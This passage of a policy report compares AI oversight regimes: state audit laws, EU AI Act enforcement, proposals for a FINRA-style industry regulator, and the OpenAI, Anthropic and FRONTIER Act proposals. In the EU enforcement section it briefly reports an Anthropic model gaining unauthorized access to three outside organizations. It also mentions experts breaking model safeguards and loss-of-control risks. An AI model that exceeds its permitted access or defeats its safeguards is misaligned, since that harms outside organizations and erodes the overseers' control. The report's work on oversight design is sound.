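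The report goes first to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The act allows redactions even if those officials ask to see the report. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public-records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit.

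The act has no procedure for contesting an audit finding. Developers have no right to see a draft, get a second opinion or appeal to the agency. A developer that thinks its auditor is wrong must still publish the report and may not redact it on the grounds of disagreement. The developer could publish a rebuttal, subject to the ban on materially false statements. The auditor must give the rationale for any deviation, which would normally mean hearing the developer's explanation, but the auditor decides what to write.

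An adverse report leads to a penalty only if the Attorney General sues and a court finds that the developer broke its framework or another duty. The act does not specify how much weight the court should give the audit. The developer could challenge the auditor's evidence in court, but if the Attorney General never sued, the published finding would stand unreviewed.

Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois duties. The state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent, and a developer that complies with it then counts as complying with the act. The federal document must require independent audits at least as strict as the Illinois ones. The White House accord probably does not qualify because its terms for auditors are looser.

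### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places further duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and to assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft. The Act itself does not require an outside evaluator for these models.

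The provisions on outside evaluators are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. Providers can sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do not sign must show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A signatory prepares a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the EU market. The report explains why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable. The signatory sends it by the time of release to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these duties. In some cases the AI Office can accept an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on the market.

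The Code also commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A signatory does not need outside evaluators if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, an existing model whose risks the signatory has good reason to consider acceptable. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

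A developer releasing its most capable model should find it hard to use the first exception, which depends partly on the new model scoring no higher on relevant benchmarks than the model it is compared with. The exception for a shortage of evaluators is more worrying, because evaluators may be scarcest for the newest and most dangerous capabilities. A signatory using either exception must justify the missing evaluation in its report to the AI Office. The public may see only a summary of that report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

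The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as scheduled in the original Act. The amendments the EU adopted earlier that year did not delay them. The Office can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The Act does not require developers to wait for such an evaluation before releasing a model, although Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) describes this as a power to evaluate models before release.

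Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the safety duties or for withholding information or access to a model.

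### Disputes under the EU Act

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. Draft procedural rules would let the provider see the Commission's file only through outside advisers, according to Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026). The provider's own engineers might then be unable to examine the technical evidence against it, although they may be best placed to find a mistake. The draft would also give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

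A provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. When a decision depends on a complex technical assessment, the courts have traditionally looked for clear errors by the Commission rather than redoing the assessment. Going to court does not suspend the decision, so a provider ordered to withdraw a model would have to keep it off the market during the case unless the court agreed to suspend the decision.

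No provider is known to have tested this route in a dispute over a model's safety. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

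Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties apply to providers that place models on the EU market, while the models behind the Hugging Face attack were experimental. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The enforcement steps reported so far are requests for information, not fines or restrictions.

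### The four laws compared

| Law | Required by release | Who verifies | Who sees the result | Who decides a dispute | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Published framework and transparency report | The developer | The public, with redactions; a state office gets internal-use summaries | A court, if the Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | As in California, plus a company disclosure statement | The developer | As in California | A court, if the Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
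| SB 315 (Illinois, from 2027) | As in New York, with the framework from 2028 | An auditor hired by the developer, yearly from 2028 | The public and state officials, with redactions | A court, if the Attorney General sues; no appeal from the audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act | Model evaluation and risk reduction; a report to the AI Office under the Code | The provider; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; the AI Office if it chooses | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary | The Commission, then the EU courts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

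Only the EU Act directly requires developers to test a model before release, but the developer usually runs or commissions the tests and decides whether to go ahead. California and New York require disclosures at release, but they mainly check over time whether a developer tells the truth and follows its own framework. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit of the developer's conduct, though the developer may release several new models between audits.

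## How would a supervised industry body work?

A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) could require developers to get approval before releasing a model, which none of the existing laws does. Thomas, Google and Hassabis each proposed such a body in 2026, and the Trump administration considered one before settling on the voluntary White House accord.

### How the idea reached the White House

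Thomas proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, while he was a student at Harvard Law School. He argued that competition was making developers cut back on safety. Anthropic had recently dropped its guarantee about the safety of new models, saying rivals were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI had shortened its testing before release. Thomas wanted Congress to create a supervising agency, which would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's self-regulatory organization (SRO). Every major developer except xAI already belonged to the Forum, but membership was voluntary and the Forum had no legal authority.

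In June Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, in a paper that links to Thomas's article. Hassabis published his essay on 14 July. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he had spent months briefing the administration, other developers and European officials, and wanted the body running before the end of the year. Several competitors welcomed his plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters and reports that Altman and Musk both called the plan thoughtful. Sacks, who has generally opposed tech regulation, also saw merit in it.

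Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg report, describes an independent regulator that would answer to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. Its backers hoped to satisfy Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI developers frustrated by improvised restrictions. The financial and AI industries would help set the standards. It was unclear which tests the body would require, who would pay for it and what role the SEC would have.

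Officials circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organization, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In the week of 17 August Trump called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who objected to the plan. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that he did not ask Trump to scrap it, but argued that any appointees should share the president's light-touch approach. Sacks was by then promoting a voluntary body like the Motion Picture Association, which rates films. He mocked the FINRA model, saying it would leave AI models "lined up in a queue". In early September the FINRA model and the voluntary body were the two options still under consideration, according to Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are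 both industry-run*.

The administration adopted neither. The accord of 29 September is voluntary, as Sacks wanted, but it has each company hire its own auditor and creates no industry body. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reports that Zuckerberg began thinking about such a pact at a state dinner the week before. Bessent lost some influence over AI policy in the same period. Trump announced on 25 September that Bessent would not be his AI czar (The Straits Times, *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*, 2026). Bessent did get a place on the new AI task force, but the director of national intelligence leads it (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

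The administration has not acted on the Treasury plan, though it does not appear to have formally withdrawn it. Hassabis's target of a working body by the end of the year now looks unachievable. The task force could still revive the idea in February, and Clayton, who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, knows the SRO model well. The White House was also considering whether to give the accord itself legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That could produce binding rules without an SRO.

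The stalled executive order could not have created the whole system. Thomas says only Congress can make membership compulsory, make the rules binding and exempt members from antitrust law when they coordinate on safety. He suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with an antitrust exemption. The participating developers would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could refuse to buy models from companies that ignored the guidelines.

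### The proposals compared

| | Google | Hassabis | Thomas | Treasury plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Any company that has developed a frontier model | Voluntary review at first, then a condition of US release | Compulsory for US developers; foreign ones follow the rules without a vote | Not public |
| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives | Mostly independent, including technical experts and open-source representatives | Independent governors outnumber industry ones by two or three | Not public |
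| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | The federal government, with no agency named | A new agency within Commerce, built from part of CAISI | SEC |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | A levy on compute providers | Unclear |
| Who checks | Outside audit firms | The body, with federal agencies, national laboratories and private auditors | The body's own enforcement staff | Unclear |

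### Choosing the board

In April, Thomas favored giving every member company a seat on the board. By July, Thomas preferred fewer industry seats, filled by a vote of the members, so that no single company could easily push through rules that hurt its rivals. Each founding developer might keep a seat for a transitional period. Elections make a difference only if there are fewer seats than companies, though. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, so a board with ten industry seats, like FINRA's, would leave few of them out.

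FINRA currently has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, and Thomas wants a similar balance. An independent governor could not have a material business relationship with a member company. A mostly independent nominating committee would propose candidates for these seats. Each candidate would need approval from a majority of the industry governors and, separately, a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could then veto the choice.

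Thomas wants both groups to respect the independent governors, but his voting rule also lets the industry block their appointment. With ten industry governors, five could keep any candidate off the board by withholding their votes. Two empty independent seats would eliminate an independent majority of two, unless departing governors stayed on until the board replaced them. Thomas offers no way to break a deadlock.

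Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas relies on these rules to protect the SRO from partisan swings, because the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The first independent governors would have to be chosen another way. Congress could name them in the statute or set up a selection committee of industry, government, civil-society and political representatives. The board would be easiest to bias at that stage, and Zuckerberg's reported advice to Trump was about appointees.

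The proposals also differ on who should serve on the board. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with a majority of independent members that included winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Under Thomas's plan, staff would draft the rules and run the tests, while the board would approve the rules and judge disputes. He therefore thinks board members need political judgment and skill in challenging companies, more like activist investors than eminent academics.

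FINRA may soon abandon the public majority that Thomas copied. On 2 November it asked the SEC to approve a board on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA argues that its professional staff control enforcement decisions and that it has not owned Nasdaq, an earlier source of conflicts, since 2006. If the SEC agrees, a future AI supervisor could also let industry governors outnumber public ones. Congress could prevent this by requiring an independent majority in the statute.

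### The supervisor and the rules

The supervisor in Thomas's design would approve the SRO's rules and budget, decide which developers must join, hear appeals, and penalize the SRO if it neglected enforcement. Thomas finds fault with every candidate for this role. The SEC has unmatched experience with SROs but can't assess a model for cyber or biological threats. The Energy Department has no culture of regulation, and Treasury is too far from the technology. A committee of several agencies would be cumbersome, while a new independent agency might take years to establish.

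Thomas proposes that the CAISI staff who test models before release leave the standards institute and form a new supervisor, which could stay within the Commerce Department. But CAISI has been unstable. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its original choice for the job, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department also imposed the export controls on Fable 5, so a developer appealing to a supervisor there might find that the department had already taken a side.

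Kahn's legal reason for choosing the SEC is that it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. That seems too strong, since the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees a similar body for the reliability of the electricity grid. In any case, Congress would need to pass a statute to bring AI developers under an SRO, and it could name any agency.

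Thomas worries that an SRO would write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop. He wants the supervisor to be able to request a rule on a particular subject by a statutory deadline, and to impose its own if the SRO's response is inadequate. The energy regulator can already order its grid body to propose a standard, but Thomas says it cannot impose consequences for a poor one. The AI supervisor would have that power to order proposals, along with the SEC's power to add to or delete from an SRO's rules.

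For example, after the Fable 5 dispute a supervisor could have given the SRO 90 days to define a serious jailbreak. If the SRO had produced a list of good practices without a pass mark, the supervisor could have written the pass mark itself. Developers would normally prefer to write such a rule themselves, and Thomas is counting on that. To stop a politicized supervisor from taking over the drafting, he would limit its edits to listed subjects and require it to give reasons and invite public comment on its requests. Courts could review disputes.

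This system might be slower than the one Thomas described in April, when he wanted minor changes, including updates to test benchmarks, to take effect immediately, with a period in which the supervisor could suspend them. FINRA makes minor rule changes this way. In July he wrote that the supervisor must approve all new rules, because the Constitution limits the power that private bodies can exercise alone. If every new benchmark counts as a new rule, the SRO loses much of its speed. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, sees the Constitution as an obstacle to the whole idea.

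Google and Hassabis say more about where the tests come from than about who approves a rule. Google would have the FARO work with federal experts to maintain a repository of benchmarks and standards, borrowing from the Frontier Model Forum and existing standards bodies. Hassabis proposes updating the tests perhaps every three months. Developers would advise on them at first, but the body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret so that no developer could train a model to pass them.

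### Money and staff

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. At that price, 30 engineers for one year would cost as much as CAISI has received in total since 2024. Google also wants to pay market rates, and Hassabis wants enough industry money for large-scale testing as well as salaries.

In April, Thomas proposed charging developers fees. He now prefers a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Foreign developers and people running open-weight models on US infrastructure would also contribute, and no single developer could threaten to withhold a large share of the budget. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum levy as a percentage of spending on compute. The SRO would still depend on some of its members for money, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also develop models,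 but they would have less leverage than if they paid voluntarily.

The SRO's staff would report to its board. Engineers on loan from member companies would help draft the rules but wouldn't enforce them. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who would meet as a committee and could warn the board directly about new risks. The SRO could license the officers who sign off on required evaluations. An officer who signed something false would risk losing a credential needed to work elsewhere in the industry. That risk might help officers resist pressure from a manager to approve a release.

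### Who would check a model

In the earlier example of the pathogen model whose safeguards failed twice in a week, the three proposals would send the model to different people. At first, only Thomas's system would have to stop the release.

Under Google's plan, the developer would hire the firm that audits its procedures each year, and the firm would send its final report confidentially to the FARO. Google does not propose having the FARO's staff test models. The developer could release the pathogen model on its own attestation, and auditors would examine the model itself only after the FARO had adopted technical standards. National-security agencies would get early access to some models through the separate voluntary program.

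In Hassabis's version, the standards body would test the model for biological, cyber and other dangers, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories where national security was involved. Private auditors would assist. During the voluntary stage, the developer could ignore a bad result. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were reliable enough to make passing compulsory.

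Under Thomas's proposal, the SRO's enforcement staff would test models and audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. A model that failed could not be used, even inside the company, until the developer fixed the problem or won its case. In April, Thomas had described developers running the required tests and submitting the results. Safety officers employed by the developers would still sign off on some evaluations.

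Each version of the body would need access to the model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Compulsory membership, which Thomas proposes, would deal with this. Google's audit starts from a predefined set of documents, which might never show that experts had broken the safeguards.

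### The case for an industry body

Thomas's main argument is that if all developers have to pass the same tests, none gains by skipping them. Without common tests, a developer that spends longer on testing releases its models later, loses customers, and may then struggle to raise money for the next one. FINRA already holds more than 3,000 competing brokerage firms to common standards, and its legal status protects that cooperation from antitrust claims.

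This argument works only if membership is compulsory. During Hassabis's voluntary stage, a developer could skip the review whenever a rival was about to release something better. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told reporters he understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary review but wanted a precise roadmap to mandatory review. That request is reasonable given the pattern Constantin describes in Washington of binding reviews becoming voluntary after companies contacted the White House.

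Advocates also think the industry knows things that a government agency would struggle to learn. Details of training data, training methods and safety tests are often trade secrets, or know-how that nobody has written down. Engineers on loan from developers could bring this knowledge to the SRO. An SRO could also change its rules faster than Congress or an ordinary agency. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports an SRO for AI because frontier AI moves faster than conventional federal rulemaking, although the same outlet published a case for abolishing SROs a year earlier.

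Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory let a government agency pay high salaries, collect fees from the industry and write rules quickly. But he says Congress has never given a direct regulator this whole package, though it has repeatedly done so for SROs. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, does have part of it. The office runs on fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale. But its salaries are nowhere near $1 million, so Thomas's point about pay is stronger than his point about funding.

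### Capture and the small membership

The most common worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, compare the plan to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. Kahn notes that FINRA's critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, have long accused it of favoring the firms that fund it. Thomas answers that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a self-regulatory organization would replace this with a public process.

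A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is unlikely to replace private lobbying. Zuckerberg's call with Trump shows how private the lobbying is now, and Meta could make the same call about an SRO. Thomas himself says the president would control the supervisor, which could veto governors and rewrite rules. A formal process would at least leave a public record of what the supervisor changed and why.

Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a board's makeup can secure independence, because public governors may develop conflicts of interest too. They would split the work among separately funded institutions. AI companies would not fund the work of defining what counts as "safe" or "tested". They would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering group MLCommons. Public-interest organizations such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology would evaluate the models. Developers would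 commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

Thomas would see the loss of industry's role in standard-setting as a serious drawback. He criticizes California's SB-813 for giving developers no direct part in writing standards, because this excludes the people who know the most. But developers could give evidence and comment on drafts without having votes. Thomas's stronger reason for giving them votes is that they are more likely to support a law that lets them help write the rules.

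Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects to Google's version in particular. Google wants the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", and Gondwe fears that a company's release schedule could look like part of the national interest. He would require a public-interest majority on the board, limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies, and public summaries of audits. Google would keep the audit reports confidential to protect trade secrets and prevent misuse of security findings. Redacted summaries, like those the Illinois law requires, would meet much of Google's concern.

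The small number of members makes capture more likely in some ways. A dozen powerful companies can coordinate more easily than 3,000 brokerages, and some own stakes in others, as Amazon does in Anthropic. Thomas accepts that the SRO would need strong independent governors, protection for whistleblowers and a supervisor willing to intervene. But he argues that a dozen developers are also much easier to watch, and that none could hide fraud among thousands of firms as Bernie Madoff did.

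Thomas also expects members to want strict enforcement against each other, because every rule burdens some companies more than others. That could be true of a rule on securing model weights if only one developer had neglected security. The argument is less convincing for a rule that would delay everyone's next model by two months, because all the members would gain from weakening it. The independent governors and the supervisor would then have to resist them.

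Established developers might also use the rules to keep out newcomers. Thomas thinks the danger is small because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in compute, so compliance adds little to the total. This will be less true if the 10^26 threshold stays in place while training gets cheaper. A small company may also find a long wait for approval harder to survive than the fees. The supervisor could raise the threshold, and newcomers could object during public comment, but only if they noticed the problem in time.

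### Foreign models and trust abroad

A US body would also have to deal with developers in other countries. Thomas would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model unless the SRO had certified the US version. For open-weight models, the supervisor would keep a registry of versions that had passed publicly funded tests. A company could deploy only a registered model and would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get around the rules, but he expects them to work better for businesses, which account for most use.

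Foreign developers would get no vote. Thomas argues that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write rules for the US market or test the hacking abilities of a model like Mythos. Foreign staff also could not get the security clearances that some tests require. Nguyen and colleagues also worry about secrecy, because a body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. They want the rules for classified results in place before the first one appears.

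They also doubt that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would accept a body funded by American industry as the judge of international standards. Google proposes that other governments automatically recognize models the FARO has verified, in return for similar treatment. Gondwe fears that poorer countries would end up adopting American approvals that ignore their concerns, such as failures in local languages. Thomas supports reciprocity in the long run, with each country testing its own companies' models and recognizing the others' approvals.

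Reciprocity would depend on other governments trusting the American tests, so Nguyen and colleagues would reserve board seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. Thomas's arguments against giving foreign companies a vote do not rule this out, because a British or Japanese official would represent a government rather than a competitor. Secrecy rules might still keep that official from seeing the results of the most sensitive tests.

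## Who else could do the checking?

Three other proposals from 2026 don't involve an industry body. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have CAISI test the most capable models but still let the developer decide whether to release them. Anthropic describes a government agency that could stop a release. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed private auditors.

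| | OpenAI | Anthropic | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI | The developer, then an independent evaluator | The developer; a licensed auditor assesses its safety practices |
| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer, unless an agency or court stops it | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order |
| What limits the decider | The developer must publish CAISI's findings and its own response | The agency needs one of four listed violations, and may have to go to court | The developer must answer the auditor's recommendations; the Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk |

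### A government evaluator without a veto

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order on voluntary review. OpenAI wants review to be compulsory, but only once CAISI has enough staff and technical skill. CAISI would then assess the most capable models' abilities, safeguards and remaining risk before public release. Congress would set thresholds for retesting, so developers could make small updates without waiting for another review. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release.

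In the earlier example of the pathogen model, CAISI's experts might defeat the safeguards twice and recommend a stronger filter. The developer could still release the model unchanged, as long as it published the findings and its response.

There are good reasons to start with advice rather than a veto. CAISI is small and has never regulated anyone, so a veto would give it power before it had a record of sound judgments. If a developer ignored its advice, customers and courts would have a public record of that. OpenAI proposes keeping developers liable for severe harms, and a plaintiff could use the record to show that the developer knew about a weakness. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognized safety evaluation.

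Publication might have helped in the Fable 5 dispute. The public learned of the CAISI researchers' favorable view of the safeguards only from Anthropic, when the government lifted its order. If CAISI had published that view before the launch, officials would have faced pressure to explain why they disagreed with their own testers.

Tests before public release would miss models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI proposes that private organizations certified by CAISI periodically assess these models. The assessors would also look at security and at progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. They would report to CAISI.

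*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology that takes its title from the blueprint, argues that this "mandatory" evaluation is closer to an advisory one. Khan's main concern is the deadline. If CAISI did not finish in time for any reason, such as a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity, and it would be weakest when several developers submitted models at once.

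Khan proposes either matching CAISI's funding to its workload or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension would also improve developers' incentives. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny benefits when CAISI is short of staff. If a slow review delayed its releases, it would have a reason to lobby for a larger CAISI budget.

An earlier House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, more than three times the total it has received since 2024. Khan expects the main shortages to be in expert staff and classified computing facilities, because testing a model takes much less computing power than training one.

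Even a well-funded CAISI could not stop a developer willing to accept bad publicity. Khan thinks disclosure and liability could work for most of the blueprint but are weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo one.

The blueprint also gives developers a large part in designing the tests. CAISI would work with them on ways to measure recursive self-improvement and would rely partly on measurements they supplied. Khan points out that there is no accepted way yet to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, so the companies could influence what counts as dangerous even if CAISI wrote the final standard. Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, get independent validation and keep control of the final wording.

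Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI wants the federal system to replace state laws on the same risks. If Congress overrode those laws before CAISI had working tests, developers would no longer have duties under SB 53, and the federal system would not yet work.

### An agency that can stop a release

Anthropic published its framework on 10 June, two days before the government ordered it to restrict Fable 5. Khan compares the proposal to the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, with the government able to block or reverse a deployment that fails. The framework is more tentative. It presents the agency's powers as "possible approaches" and suggests that lawmakers could begin with a lighter version.

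The developer would test its models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. It would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would get the unredacted report, access to the developer's most capable models and answers to reasonable questions. The evaluator would then say in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk.

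A government agency would read these documents and look for any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published a required risk report, independent evaluation or system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model).
2. The evaluator had a conflict of interest or was not qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with their safeguards.

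Only the fourth violation is about danger; the others are about whether a proper check took place. For any of them, the agency could seek remedies including a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem.

Anthropic also suggests "cabined discretion", one of several optional safeguards against overbroad or inappropriate use of the agency's power. Under it, the agency could act only after someone outside it had found a danger, not on its own assessment of risk. This would protect developers from an official who had misread a technical report or wanted to punish a company for its politics. Lawmakers could combine it with a rule that the agency must treat equally capable models alike.

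In the Fable 5 dispute, the first rule would have stopped the agency from relying on the NSA's view that someone could remove the model's guardrails. The agency would have needed the developer's assessment or an independent evaluation to find a significant catastrophic risk. The second rule would have required officials to consider Anthropic's evidence that eight other models could produce the same demonstration.

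The limit could also stop the agency from acting on a real danger. Suppose intelligence officers learned that a criminal group had found a way around a model's safeguards, and the evaluator had missed it. The agency would have no finding of danger to cite. It might argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, but that would be a slow and indirect way to deal with an urgent threat.

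Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to be able to do the independent evaluation itself. If the same agency also enforced the rules, its own finding could count as the fourth violation, so the limit would no longer restrain it. Lawmakers could avoid this by having CAISI evaluate models and another agency enforce the rules.

Under this framework, the government would not approve each model before release. A developer would publish a system card when it released a significantly more capable model, but the evaluator could be reviewing a risk report from months earlier. The pathogen model might therefore be on sale before an outsider had identified a violation. The evaluator might also be lenient, since developers could look for the least demanding one.

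### Competing licensed auditors

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways to meet those goals. In 2025 Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version called "private governance". Developers that earned a certificate from a licensed private body would receive some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

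California became the first state to pass a law of this kind. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with AB 1405, a related law on AI auditors. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813. The January draft would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). In the final version, the state's Government Operations Agency runs a voluntary system that takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The agency will set requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of independent verification organizations (IVOs) and convene working groups to help identify safety standards. McNerney's office does not list protection from liability among the bill's features.

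AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 is voluntary, so a developer can meet its duties under SB 53 without hiring an IVO.

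The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July after criticism of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. More than 200 state legislators had opposed that draft's limits on state AI laws. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the new bill and quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

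### Who would have to hire an IVO, and for what

The bill applies to anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model. It puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those that have earned over $50 million in the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they followed it, much as in Illinois. The auditor would not need a license.

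A "very large" developer, one that has earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period, would also have to hire an IVO. The duty would begin a year after the government licensed the first IVO able to take on the work, or 90 days after the company crossed the threshold, whichever was later. If no suitable organization applied for a license, the duty would never begin.

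King notes that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion and escape the requirement because it had little revenue. King would apply the requirement to developers that passed either threshold. The government could raise the 10^26 computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

The IVO would carry out a substantive audit of the developer's framework, its management, and how it monitors and reduces risks, including risks from internal use. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and computer systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. If it learned something that invalidated an earlier favorable finding, it would have seven days to report it.

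The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO estimates a one-in-10,000 chance each year that a model will help someone kill a million people. That is an expected 100 deaths a year, and the developer could argue that the model's contribution to medicine saves more lives. The IVO would have to consider the likelihood and size of both the benefits and the risks, but the bill sets no maximum for the risk. Two competent IVOs could easily reach different conclusions about the same model.

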